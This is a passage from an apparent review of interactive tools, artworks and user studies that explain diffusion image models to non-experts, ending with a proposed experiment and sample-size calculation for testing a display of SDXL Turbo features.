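The view also draws each picture's path through the denoising steps as a line of points on a flat map. The map is made with UMAP, a method designed to reduce long lists of numbers to two coordinates while keeping similar lists close together. Users can see the two paths separate, but the distance between them on the screen is weak evidence of how much they differ, because UMAP doesn't preserve large distances reliably.

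Users can also adjust the random seed and the guidance scale. *Interactive Visual Learning for Stable Diffusion* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what someone might learn from this with an invented policymaker, Troy, who wants artists to be paid when a model uses their work. Troy learns how the seed and the prompt affect the picture, and concludes that analysing pictures without their prompts can't show how an artist's work contributed to them. This may be true, but an artist's contribution also depends on training, which the tool leaves out.

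*Diffusion Explainer* shows only precomputed pictures, so it runs quickly on an ordinary computer, but users can't try a prompt of their own that they expect to fail. Lee and colleagues report more than 10,300 users from 124 countries, and they also tested the tool with 56 non-experts. Users learn that a network predicts noise, but the tool doesn't show how the network represents any concept, such as a bunny.

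### Adjusting one feature at a time

Surkov and colleagues' website, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, shows the pictures that most activate a few features from each of the four blocks, such as folders for one feature and kitchen islands for another. Below these, visitors can strengthen seven features with sliders and see how the pictures change.

Another slider sets which of the original SDXL's 25 denoising steps receive a feature, from all of them to only the last five. Visitors can use it to check whether a late change still affects the layout. A separate slider sets how many features are moved between two pictures in RIEBench, from 1 to 64. The matching slider for neurons goes from 1,000 to 64,000, so even visitors who know nothing about dictionaries can see that the same kind of edit involves far more neurons than features.

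The site opens with an animation of a brush painting features onto a picture. It later repeats the animation with a preview of each feature, generated from an empty prompt. A linked demo lets visitors explore more than 20,000 features.

The site identifies features by block and number, such as "down.2.1 #1802". This avoids the risk of a misleading name but doesn't help a beginner find a feature for hats. The numbers also hint at how the examples were chosen. For three of the blocks, the gallery shows features 0, 1 and 2, which were probably not picked for their looks. For mid.0 it shows features 3, 50 and 609, and the strength sliders use numbers such as 1802 and 4473, so somebody probably selected those. Visitors who try only the sliders may therefore get too favourable an impression of a typical feature.

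*Unboxing SDXL Turbo* presents the roles of the four blocks as a hypothesis, which is good practice for any public display. The paper doesn't report who visits or what they learn.

### Painting with groups of features

The interpretability company Goodfire released Paint With Ember in 2025 and described it in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*. The app replaces the usual prompt box with a canvas. Users choose a concept and paint it where they want it, and can then drag it elsewhere or erase it. Each brushstroke changes activations in block down.2.1 of SDXL Turbo.

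Goodfire trained its own sparse autoencoder for this block, with 10,240 features. Hundreds of them are active in a typical picture, which is too many to paint with, so the app combines them into groups using non-negative matrix factorisation:

X ≈ W H

X holds the strength of every feature at each of the 256 positions. H defines each group as a weighted mix of features, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. None of the numbers can be negative. Goodfire found that three to eight groups per picture usually gave the most intuitive results. Goodfire calls these groups factors, but they are labeled concepts in the app.

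Suppose a "cat head" group has a weight of 2 on a feature for eyes and 1 on a feature for fur. Painting the group at strength 3 gives the two features strengths of 6 and 3 at the painted position. Dragging it moves the 3 to another position in W. Users can also edit H, for example by raising the weight for eyes from 2 to 4, which changes the cat's head wherever they have painted it. Goodfire used this kind of edit to turn a sailboat into something more like a ship with large sails.

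Grouping also helps with concepts that the dictionary splits across several features. Goodfire found no single feature for a whole cat's head, but it lists nine for parts or styles of cats. Painting with the group produced a cat's head, while painting with only its strongest feature produced a strange creature. However, the app computes the groups separately for each picture, so "cat head" may be a different mix of features in another picture. Users could easily assume that it is one fixed thing inside the model.

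Goodfire named individual features by giving the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet three pictures per feature, generated from an empty prompt with different seeds. The names therefore describe what a feature adds to a picture, which is what someone painting with the features needs to know. Users can search the names on a map of all the features.

Some features can teach users more about the model than a list of objects would. Painting the "hands on face in distress" feature onto a monkey makes it touch its face with its paws, and painting it onto a Minecraft character makes the character do the same with its block-shaped arms. The feature seems to represent a gesture that the model can adapt to different bodies.

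Other features don't suit this kind of display, such as one that is active only in the corners of the picture and another that is active only along the top edge. Goodfire acknowledges that the previews and names of such features are often uninterpretable or misleading. It also leaves them out when it forms the groups, because otherwise some groups appear as stripes along the borders. Leaving them out makes the app easier to use, but it may give people the impression that everything in the model has a name.

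The public version of Goodfire's app accepts prompts only for style, because people enjoyed this more in user testing. With open-ended prompts, the text and the painted concepts could conflict and produce unexpected results. Goodfire doesn't say how many people took part in the testing or what they understood. The conflicts may have annoyed users, but they could also have shown them that a painted feature is only one influence on the picture.

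### Art as explanation

Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *XAIxArts Manifesto* (XAIxArts stands for explainable AI for the arts) that most explanations of AI are "technocentric", meaning they focus on mechanisms or productivity. They want explanations to also cover biased training data, energy use and effects on society, and they encourage artists to use glitches to reveal how AI works. The manifesto came out of a 2024 conference workshop with 39 researchers and creative practitioners. Conference attendees then commented on a poster version with sticky notes.

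They have a point, since none of the tools described so far shows whose pictures went into the training data. But the paper by Bryan-Kinns and colleagues is a call to action and doesn't test whether art helps people understand AI. A glitch can also show that a model is fragile without indicating why.

Hemment, Currie and colleagues make a related argument in *AI in the Public Eye* (2023), after workshops with academics from several disciplines and three professional artists. They find that critical AI art can connect technical systems to questions of power, and that it emphasizes "interpretation over explanation". The study reports the artists' intentions and strategies, so it doesn't show how audiences interpreted the works.

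*Diffusion TV* (Sihwa Park, 2026) describes an installation built from a 1987 television. Turning the antenna moves the picture between noise and a clear image of an animal, and the sound becomes clearer as the picture does. The tuning knob switches between three channels, for extinct, endangered and imagined future animals. When an animal becomes clear, a short caption appears, and a few seconds later the noise for the next animal begins. The Computer Vision Foundation's online art gallery lists Nam June Paik's *Egg Grows* as an inspiration for the work.

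Stable Diffusion XL generated the pictures beforehand, and Park saved the result of every denoising step, so turning the antenna selects one of the saved steps. This shows the process honestly, because the steps are real. The metaphor is less accurate, because a television antenna picks up a picture that already exists, while a diffusion model makes one. Visitors could conclude that the animal was already hidden in the noise. Showing two different animals generated from the same noise with different prompts would help correct this.

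Park showed the work at an electronic art symposium in Seoul in May 2025 and describes visitors' reactions from personal observations and video recordings, not a structured study. Older visitors used the controls intuitively, while some younger ones struggled with the old television. People generally seemed to find the antenna engaging, but some didn't explore all the content or expected the television to do more. Park says the installation doesn't guarantee a precise understanding of diffusion models, and plans a structured study of audiences.

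In *Attention of a Kiss*, Cole and Grierson (2025) use attention maps as material for video art. They built a tool for Wan 2.1, a text-to-video model, that saves the cross-attention maps for a chosen word. The version they used has 30 layers with 12 heads each, so every word has 360 maps per denoising step. A web interface lets artists view the average for each step or layer, or the map from a single head. The title work shows the map for "kiss" developing from noise into a recognisable scene. Another work uses the maps for "cinematic" from eight kissing scenes, and most signs of the people's identity and gender disappear in these maps.

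The interface shows particularly well how early layout forms. At step 2 of 15, the video still looks like noise, but the attention map already shows the rough composition. A visitor can see this without knowing any mathematics, and it agrees with the evidence from image models.

A third work places a kiss next to a collision between planets, and its caption says that their similar maps reveal how the network "sees *impact*". The maps don't support this, because two blurred shapes coming together look alike whatever the model represents, and the artists also inverted the colours of one map. The pairing works as a metaphor, but someone in a gallery may take the caption as a finding, though Cole and Grierson report no audience data. They warn elsewhere that the maps reveal only a narrow part of the model's behaviour.

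Artists can also change the model themselves. *Explainability-in-Action* (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2025) presents a plugin for model bending, the practice of altering a model's internal activity for creative purposes. The name comes from circuit bending, in which musicians rewire toys and synthesisers to produce unexpected sounds. The plugin works in ComfyUI, an open-source program where users build an image generator's workflow by connecting boxes on the screen. An artist picks a layer from a diagram of the model, then chooses an operation such as adding noise, multiplying the activations or rotating them. In one example, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier rotated the activations of selected layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping a portrait's prompt and seed fixed.

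Model bending gives artists much more freedom than a slider with a fixed range, and the plugin can also alter the text vectors and the image decoder. But rotating a whole layer changes everything the layer represents at once. If this badly distorts the face, the artist learns that the layer matters to the picture, but not which concepts it contains. *Patch Explorer* lets users control single attention heads, so it is better for finding something as specific as a horn. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier say artists can develop an intuition for each component through long practice. This is plausible, but they report no study of artists using the plugin.

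### Writing a caption for a feature

Suppose we want to show museum visitors a feature of SDXL Turbo that is active on the bunting and strings of lights behind the sloth at the barbecue. We have run three checks, with invented results. Of 50 pictures drawn at random from those that activate the feature, 34 show party decorations, and most of the others show market stalls. Of 100 pictures with party decorations, 62 activate the feature. Adding the feature to 20 outdoor scenes produced decorations in 15.

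The caption could read:

> We call this pattern of activity "party decorations". While SDXL Turbo makes a picture, the pattern is often strongest where balloons, bunting or strings of lights appear. When we strengthened it in 20 outdoor scenes, decorations appeared in 15.

The caveat should be next to the caption, in letters of the same size:

> We chose this name after looking at examples. About a third of the pictures that activate the pattern show something else, often market stalls. The pattern was inactive in 38 of 100 pictures with party decorations, so the model can also draw them without it.

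The picture set could include 12 pictures that activate the feature, four chosen at random from each of the strong, medium and weak ranges. A button would switch on a heat map of where the feature is active. Without the heat map, visitors may mistakenly name the guests or the garden, as labelling models do. Next to these, we would put four pictures of decorated parties that don't activate the feature.

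Showing only the strongest images can mislead visitors, even though those images look more convincing. If the nine strongest all show balloons, visitors will reasonably conclude that the feature is always about decorations, although decorations appeared in only 34 of the 50 randomly sampled pictures. The strongest images are still useful if we explain how we chose them and include some ordinary ones in the display.

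A one-word label can also mislead. If we called the feature "Party", people would expect the guests and the barbecue to vanish when we removed it. "Decorations" is closer, but someone might expect it to include wallpaper or jewellery. In Goodfire's cat example, a visitor who painted with a feature labelled "cat" would have got the strange creature.

Verbs need the same care. "The model knows what a party is" goes well beyond what we tested, because the feature might respond to small bright shapes hanging in a row. Even people who build these tools use such language. Goodfire asks which features the model "is thinking about" at each position, and Cole and Grierson say that attention maps let artists "see what the model sees". Visitors have no reason to read these phrases as shorthand, as specialists may. "Is active on" and "adds" are just as short and describe what we measured.

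Finally, we should show the effect at several strengths. Suppose that adding the feature at strength 1 produces one extra string of lights, strength 3 fills the garden with balloons, and strength 8 turns the guests' heads into balloons. If we showed only strength 3, the feature would seem to add decorations and change nothing else. A row of pictures from the same prompt and noise, starting with the unchanged one, would show how the effect grows and when the picture breaks down. A second row could repeat the test with a random vector for comparison.

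The display should also include a picture with the feature's own contribution removed, so that visitors can see whether the lights are still there.

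## Testing whether an explanation improves understanding

People can enjoy a display of a model's features and still misunderstand how the model works. To find out whether the display helped, we have to know what they believed before seeing it and then ask them questions they could get wrong.

### What people believe about image generators

Many people believe that an image generator searches for existing pictures and combines them. In *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023) asked 35 visitors to a Finnish science event how such a system works. Thirteen described something like a search engine, and 11 described mixing or merging existing pictures. Only four distinguished between training, when the model learns from pictures, and generation, when it uses what it has learned. This was in 2022, and only about a third of the visitors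 surveyed had ever tried an image generator, so many were probably guessing.

People who use the tools hold similar beliefs. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, studied 17 visual artists and hobbyists, 14 of whom had used image generators. Ten agreed that they understood the inner workings of these tools. But when the participants explained how the tools work, five described searching for online images and combining them, and another five described retrieving results from an existing dataset. The paper doesn't give the number who both claimed to understand the tools and gave one of these explanations, but it must be at least three, because each group included ten of the 17 participants.

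These beliefs affect what people do when a picture goes wrong. Several participants blamed their own prompts, and one said, "It's all about the prompt". Someone who believes this may keep rewording a prompt when a different random seed would have been enough. The beliefs also matter for arguments about copyright. A system that retrieved its pictures would be copying every time, but searches of Stable Diffusion have found copies only occasionally.

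Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, reports on interviews with 20 people about pictures from Stable Diffusion. The interviewees came up with a wide range of folk theories, or informal explanations of their own, and attributed various "mental states" to the model.

A wrong idea of the mechanism isn't always a problem. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) note that people can use a refrigerator's controls without knowing how it cools. They argue that a useful mental model (a person's internal picture of a system) has to let the person predict what the system will do. In their experiment, 1,250 people saw social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of the ranking. The participants then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm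 would rank higher.

People predicted best when they recognised an algorithm's concept, could think of it as a single idea, and would have applied it in the same way. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms as simple as counting certain words. The same may be true of image features. A feature called "tuxedo" that also responds to dark cloth would fail the last condition, and might be hard to predict even with a very good display.

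Asking people how a system works and asking them to predict its behaviour can therefore give different results. For example, someone might describe denoising correctly but predict the model's pictures badly. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, list interviews, comprehension scales, prediction tests and drawings among the methods researchers use. They note that the methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare.

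### How people rated Diffusion Explainer

Lee and colleagues tested Diffusion Explainer, their website about how Stable Diffusion works, with 56 people they recruited online. The participants were interested in image generation but said they knew little about AI. Everyone used both the website and a popular blog post about Stable Diffusion, and half started with the blog post. The session took about 40 minutes. Participants then rated how well the website and the blog post had each explained various topics.

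| Average rating in Lee and colleagues (out of 5) | Diffusion Explainer | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt guides the picture | 4.18 | 3.55 |
| What the guidance scale does | 4.29 | 2.91 |
| What the random seed does | 4.25 | 2.88 |
| How changing the prompt changes the picture | 4.16 | 2.86 |

Overall, 44 of the 56 preferred Diffusion Explainer. The largest gaps were for settings that users could change on the website but only read about in the blog post. The blog post covered the U-net and training in more depth.

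The study didn't score participants' knowledge, so we can't tell how much anyone learned. Participants answered three quiz questions after each explanation, but these only checked that they had used it. One asked which guidance values Diffusion Explainer offers. Lee and colleagues kept only people who got at least two of the three right for both explanations, so the ratings leave out some people who paid little attention or got confused. The ratings also cover only explanations of how a model makes a picture, not of the concepts it has learned, so they are little evidence of whether a display of features would work.

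Liu and colleagues' study shows why ratings are a weak substitute for a test. They gave their 17 participants a comic-style tutorial on how image generators learn from labelled pictures and interpret prompts, and 16 said it helped them understand the text-to-image AI. One participant had said beforehand that the AI would "go around the web to look for pictures of dog". Afterwards he said that too much information in a prompt could overload the AI. He had learned something about writing prompts, but he may still have believed that the AI searches the web. Liu and colleagues don't report how many participants still held that belief at the end.

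Participants also underreported their confusion. One rated himself "not confused" by a task even though the first few pictures lacked the cat he was supposed to produce. When the researchers asked, he admitted the task had been "a little bit confusing".

### Interactive and static explanations

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (*Thinking Like a Scientist*, 2025) ran a larger experiment that did test knowledge. They assigned 605 people to an interactive web tutorial, a PDF with the same explanations, or no tutorial, and gave each person one of four topics: fairness, diversity, how datasets shape AI, or language models. Participants answered multiple-choice questions before and after about real AI incidents, such as a recruiting tool that ranked women lower.

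According to the abstract, interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy", and scores rose in three of the four interactive groups. On the dataset topic, for example, the average rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1, but people with no tutorial also improved, from 0.46 to 0.58. Answering the questions once may have helped them the second time, or the later questions may have been easier.

The better comparison is between the three formats, adjusted for earlier scores. The PDF group scored about 1 percentage point lower than the interactive group, and the group with no tutorial scored about 4 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. With about 200 people per format, the results make it unlikely that the interactive version beats the PDF by more than about 7 points.

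Zhao and colleagues also claim that the interactive tutorials helped people apply what they had learned to other topics. Their main evidence is that people in most interactive groups scored about as well on other topics as on their own. This measure can favor a group that learned little about its own topic. The people who studied language models did very well on it, although their scores on their own topic had declined. A separate analysis found that people with no tutorial scored 14 points lower on other topics than the interactive group, while the PDF group's scores did not differ significantly from the interactive group's. This is some evidence that a tutorial is better than none, but the analysis adjusts for people's post-tutorial scores on their own topic, which the tutorial could have changed.

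The results for language models are the most relevant to a display of model internals. Scores on this topic fell in all three groups, but people's ratings of their own AI literacy rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale with the interactive tutorial and by 0.15 with the PDF. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that both tutorials worked. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than the other topics, but the later questions may just have been harder, since scores also fell in the group with no tutorial.

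The test was also very short, with only two questions before the tutorial on each person's own topic. A person who scored 10 points higher than someone else before the tutorial scored only about 2 points higher afterwards, on average. A test this short can detect a difference between large groups, but it is a poor measure of any one person's understanding.

### Letting non-experts change a language model

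The closest controlled test of interpretability tools on non-experts also uses language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website with two research techniques. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they are closest to, and activation patching swaps activations between prompts. A user can drag an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into "The Colosseum is in the city of", which in the paper's example changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

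In a randomized study, people with no formal AI background used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive site that shows how the parts of a small language model fit together. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The final analysis included 61 people. One question was about what a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is. The correct option was that it is newly generated text that doesn't come from a record of the model's internal steps.

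| Result in Lincroft and colleagues | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble using the interface | 34% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |

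The PatchLens group got 1.22 fewer questions right than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. So people may have learned considerably more from Transformer Explainer, or about the same amount from both. PatchLens is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about a third of a question.

Several details make even this difference uncertain. People in the Transformer Explainer group were more interested in AI to begin with. One question used the word "weights", which is covered in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. Leaving out that question reduced the gap to 0.91 questions. Including six people the researchers had excluded, most for changing their answers to get into the study, reduced the gap to 0.54. The study had no pre-test and no group without a tool, so we can't tell how much people learned from either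 site.

The questions also had to be ones that users of either site could answer, so most were about how language models produce text in general. None covered what a successful patch shows, or how it differs from merely finding a word inside the model. PatchLens users may have learned this without it raising their scores.

The difference in prompts is large, but the two sites also encouraged different behaviour. PatchLens does nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each part of its tutorial suggests that users try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. Many PatchLens users kept the form of a tutorial question and changed its content. To show that the model has only the current text to work with, the tutorial asks it about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier. One person asked about a favourite pet instead. This suggests that a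 display of image features should offer a few experiments that people can easily adapt, such as adding a feature to a picture of their choice.

PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand, the only one of four experience ratings on which the groups clearly differed. They had more trouble than the other group with the controls but less with the vocabulary. An easier session doesn't necessarily mean people learned more, and PatchLens users had the lower average score.

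Anyone who used self-ratings to decide which site taught more would have chosen the wrong one. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, but they answered only 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the other group. Within each group, though, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52.

### Reading too much into a heat map

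Lincroft and colleagues also summarise research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a model's answer. Schuff and colleagues found that readers assumed the highlighted parts had caused the answer even when the model did not rely on them. Kaur and colleagues found that people who work with machine learning also trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and drew conclusions that the methods could not support.

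Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on the logit lens for 13 philosophy graduate students. Ten rated themselves "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heat maps, and participants struggled to connect the map to what the model was doing. Some became less confident, and one said, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The researchers interpret this as people becoming more realistic about what they knew, because those who lost confidence had been the most confident at the start and were still making competent observations.

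Heat maps of generated pictures may be even easier to overinterpret, since a map that neatly covers the sloth's suit looks convincing even when no intervention has tested it. Displays that label objects carry a similar risk. In an early version of Liu and colleagues' tutorial, users clicked on red dots to learn about the sofa and the rug in a picture of a living room. Computer vision researchers warned that this could make people think the model works through a scene one object at a time, so Liu and colleagues redesigned it. A page of features named after objects could easily give the same impression.

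### A study of image features

A brief search of preprints found no controlled study that shows an image generator's features to non-specialists and measures how their beliefs change. In the experiments on image classifiers described earlier, people predicted which picture would activate a unit more strongly. That tests whether they understood the unit, but not whether they better understood how the model works afterward.

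A study could use two groups. People in the feature group would spend 20 minutes with six features of one named model. For each feature, they would see its name, a range of pictures that activate it, heat maps, and a slider that strengthens or weakens it. The control group would spend the same time on a similar page with the same example pictures and their prompts, but without names, heat maps or sliders. Instead of pictures edited with the slider, they would see ordinary pictures generated from the same prompts. The control group would let us separate the effect of the features from the effect of looking at many generated pictures and answering questions about them.

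The choice of features determines what the result applies to. In an appendix, Surkov and colleagues show the first five and last five features of each block, with three pictures that strongly activate each feature and versions of those pictures with the feature strengthened or weakened. The features are in no meaningful order, so these 40 are effectively a random sample. If we drew 24 of them and showed each person six at random, the result would apply to typical features of that model. If we instead picked six attractive features, we would test only whether a carefully chosen display can work.

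With enough money, we could add a group that sees the same display with the names and heat maps shuffled among the features. If these people feel they understand the model as well as the feature group does, their feeling doesn't depend on whether the explanation is right. We would have to tell them about the shuffling at the end.

Everyone would take one test before the display, another straight afterwards and a third two weeks later. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lincroft and colleagues tested people again after a delay, so we don't know how long any of the effects last. We would write three versions of the test and vary their order between people, so that lower scores on a harder version wouldn't be mistaken for forgetting. The first test could teach people something, but it would do so in both groups.

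### What to ask

Each test would begin with an open question: how does this system make a picture from a prompt? This question must come before any multiple-choice ones, because their options can suggest ideas to participants. Two raters who don't know which group a participant was in or when they took the test would then check whether each answer mentions searching for, retrieving or combining pictures. The raters need clear rules and some practice. When two PatchLens researchers independently coded their participants' comments, their agreement was below the usual standards (0.47, where 1 is perfect), and they had to settle the differences by discussion.

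The main score would come from 13 multiple-choice questions, seven of which would ask people to predict new pictures. For example, one might ask whether most of 20 new pictures made from the prompt "a white stop sign on the road" will show a white sign. People who have seen that the model's features for stop signs and for red are linked have a reason to answer no. We would generate the 20 pictures only after writing the question, and they would determine the right answer.

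Three questions would be about copying. They should include both false statements, such as that the model joins pictures it finds online, and true ones, such as that image generators have sometimes produced near-copies of training pictures. Otherwise, people who have learned only that "it isn't a collage" could get full marks while believing that copying never happens. The questions should also specify that the system can't search the web, as several PatchLens questions do, because a product may combine a generator with a search tool.

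The last three questions would be about bias. In one, we could state that a model has an internal pattern for women and ask whether this is enough to show that the model stereotypes them (it isn't). In another, we could state that only one of 60 pictures of pilots that a model generated from one prompt shows a woman, and ask what we can conclude. The best answer choice would be a conclusion about only that model and that prompt.

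These questions should not use words such as "feature" or "activation", which only one group would have learned. We could add a few questions about interventions, such as what happens to a picture of a cat and a dog if we weaken a pattern that is active on dogs' heads. But we should score them separately, because the feature group will have practised with similar sliders. If that group does better only on these questions, it has learned to use the display but may not understand ordinary pictures any better.

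We could also show people a heat map for "tuxedo" and ask whether the tuxedo would disappear if we blocked the word's influence in the marked area. The right answer is that we can't tell from the map alone. Some of these questions should include the result of an intervention, so that people can't score well by always answering "can't tell".

### Understanding, confidence, trust and enjoyment

After each multiple-choice question, people would say how likely they think their answer is to be right. Suppose that before the display they are 60% confident on average and right 50% of the time, and that afterwards they are 80% confident and right 55% of the time. They have learned a little, but the gap between their confidence and accuracy has grown from 10 to 25 points. This could leave someone who has to judge a claim about AI in court or in a newsroom worse off.

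Studies should separately ask people to rate how well they feel they understand the system, both before and after they answer the questions. For example, people could rate their agreement with "I could explain how this system makes a picture". Lincroft and colleagues asked for this rating only afterwards, when people may already have realized from the questions what they didn't know.

An explanation that increases trust doesn't necessarily improve understanding. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru, who briefly taught people how ChatGPT works and where it fails. Afterwards, people followed its wrong recommendations as often as before and ignored its right ones more often. A simple trust rating can't show whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A better test would show people 20 feature names with some evidence for each, ten of them right and ten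 wrong, and ask which they accept. Someone who accepts eight right names and seven wrong ones is more trusting than someone who accepts seven right names and three wrong ones, but the second person judges more names correctly, 14 compared with 11.

| What we measure | Example | What would count as an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Will most new pictures show a white stop sign? | More right answers than in the control group |
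| Confidence | How likely is it that your answer is right? | A smaller gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Felt understanding | "I could explain how this system makes a picture" | None by itself |
| Trust | Which of these 20 feature names do you accept? | Fewer wrong names accepted, without losing right ones |
| Enjoyment | "I enjoyed using this page" | None for understanding, but people may stay longer |

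Enjoyment matters more outside the experiment, because museum visitors aren't paid to stay. Four of the 17 people in Liu and colleagues' study were reluctant to engage fully with the tutorial because they preferred to follow their own instincts. An explanation that works in a paid session could therefore have little effect in public if few people choose to use it.

### How many people to recruit

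The PatchLens result lets us estimate how many people the study needs. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people whose scores have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

SE = s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34 extends 1.56 either side of the estimate. This is about two standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.78. With groups of 32 and 29, the standard error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1/32 + 1/29), or 0.256. Dividing 0.78 by 0.256 gives a standard deviation of about 3.04 questions.

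The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference of d questions is then approximately

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a difference of one question, n is 2 × 7.84 × 9.24, or about 145 people per group. One question out of 13 is about 8 percentage points, which seems a reasonable minimum for a display that takes 20 minutes. Detecting half a question would take four times as many people, about 580 per group. With about 30 people per group, Lincroft and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more.

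Adjusting for pre-test scores can reduce the number of people we need. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, we need only 1 − r² times as many people. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number from 145 to 109. But Zhao and colleagues' short test suggests a correlation of only about 0.2, which would still require about 139 people, so it is safer to plan for 145.

Some people won't come back after two weeks. If a quarter drop out, we have to start with 194 per group, or 388 in total, to have 145 left in each. Lincroft and colleagues paid $12 for an hour, and at that rate 388 people would cost about $4,700 before fees and any payment for the delayed test. The group with mixed-up names would add another 194 people. We would also have to check whether more people drop out of one group than the other. If those who found the features confusing don't return, the delayed scores will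 make the display look better than it was.

The standard deviation of 3.04 comes from a test about language models, and a test about pictures could have a different one. If it were 4, we would need about 251 people per group. A pilot with a few dozen people would give a rough estimate of the standard deviation and show which questions are too easy or too confusing to keep.
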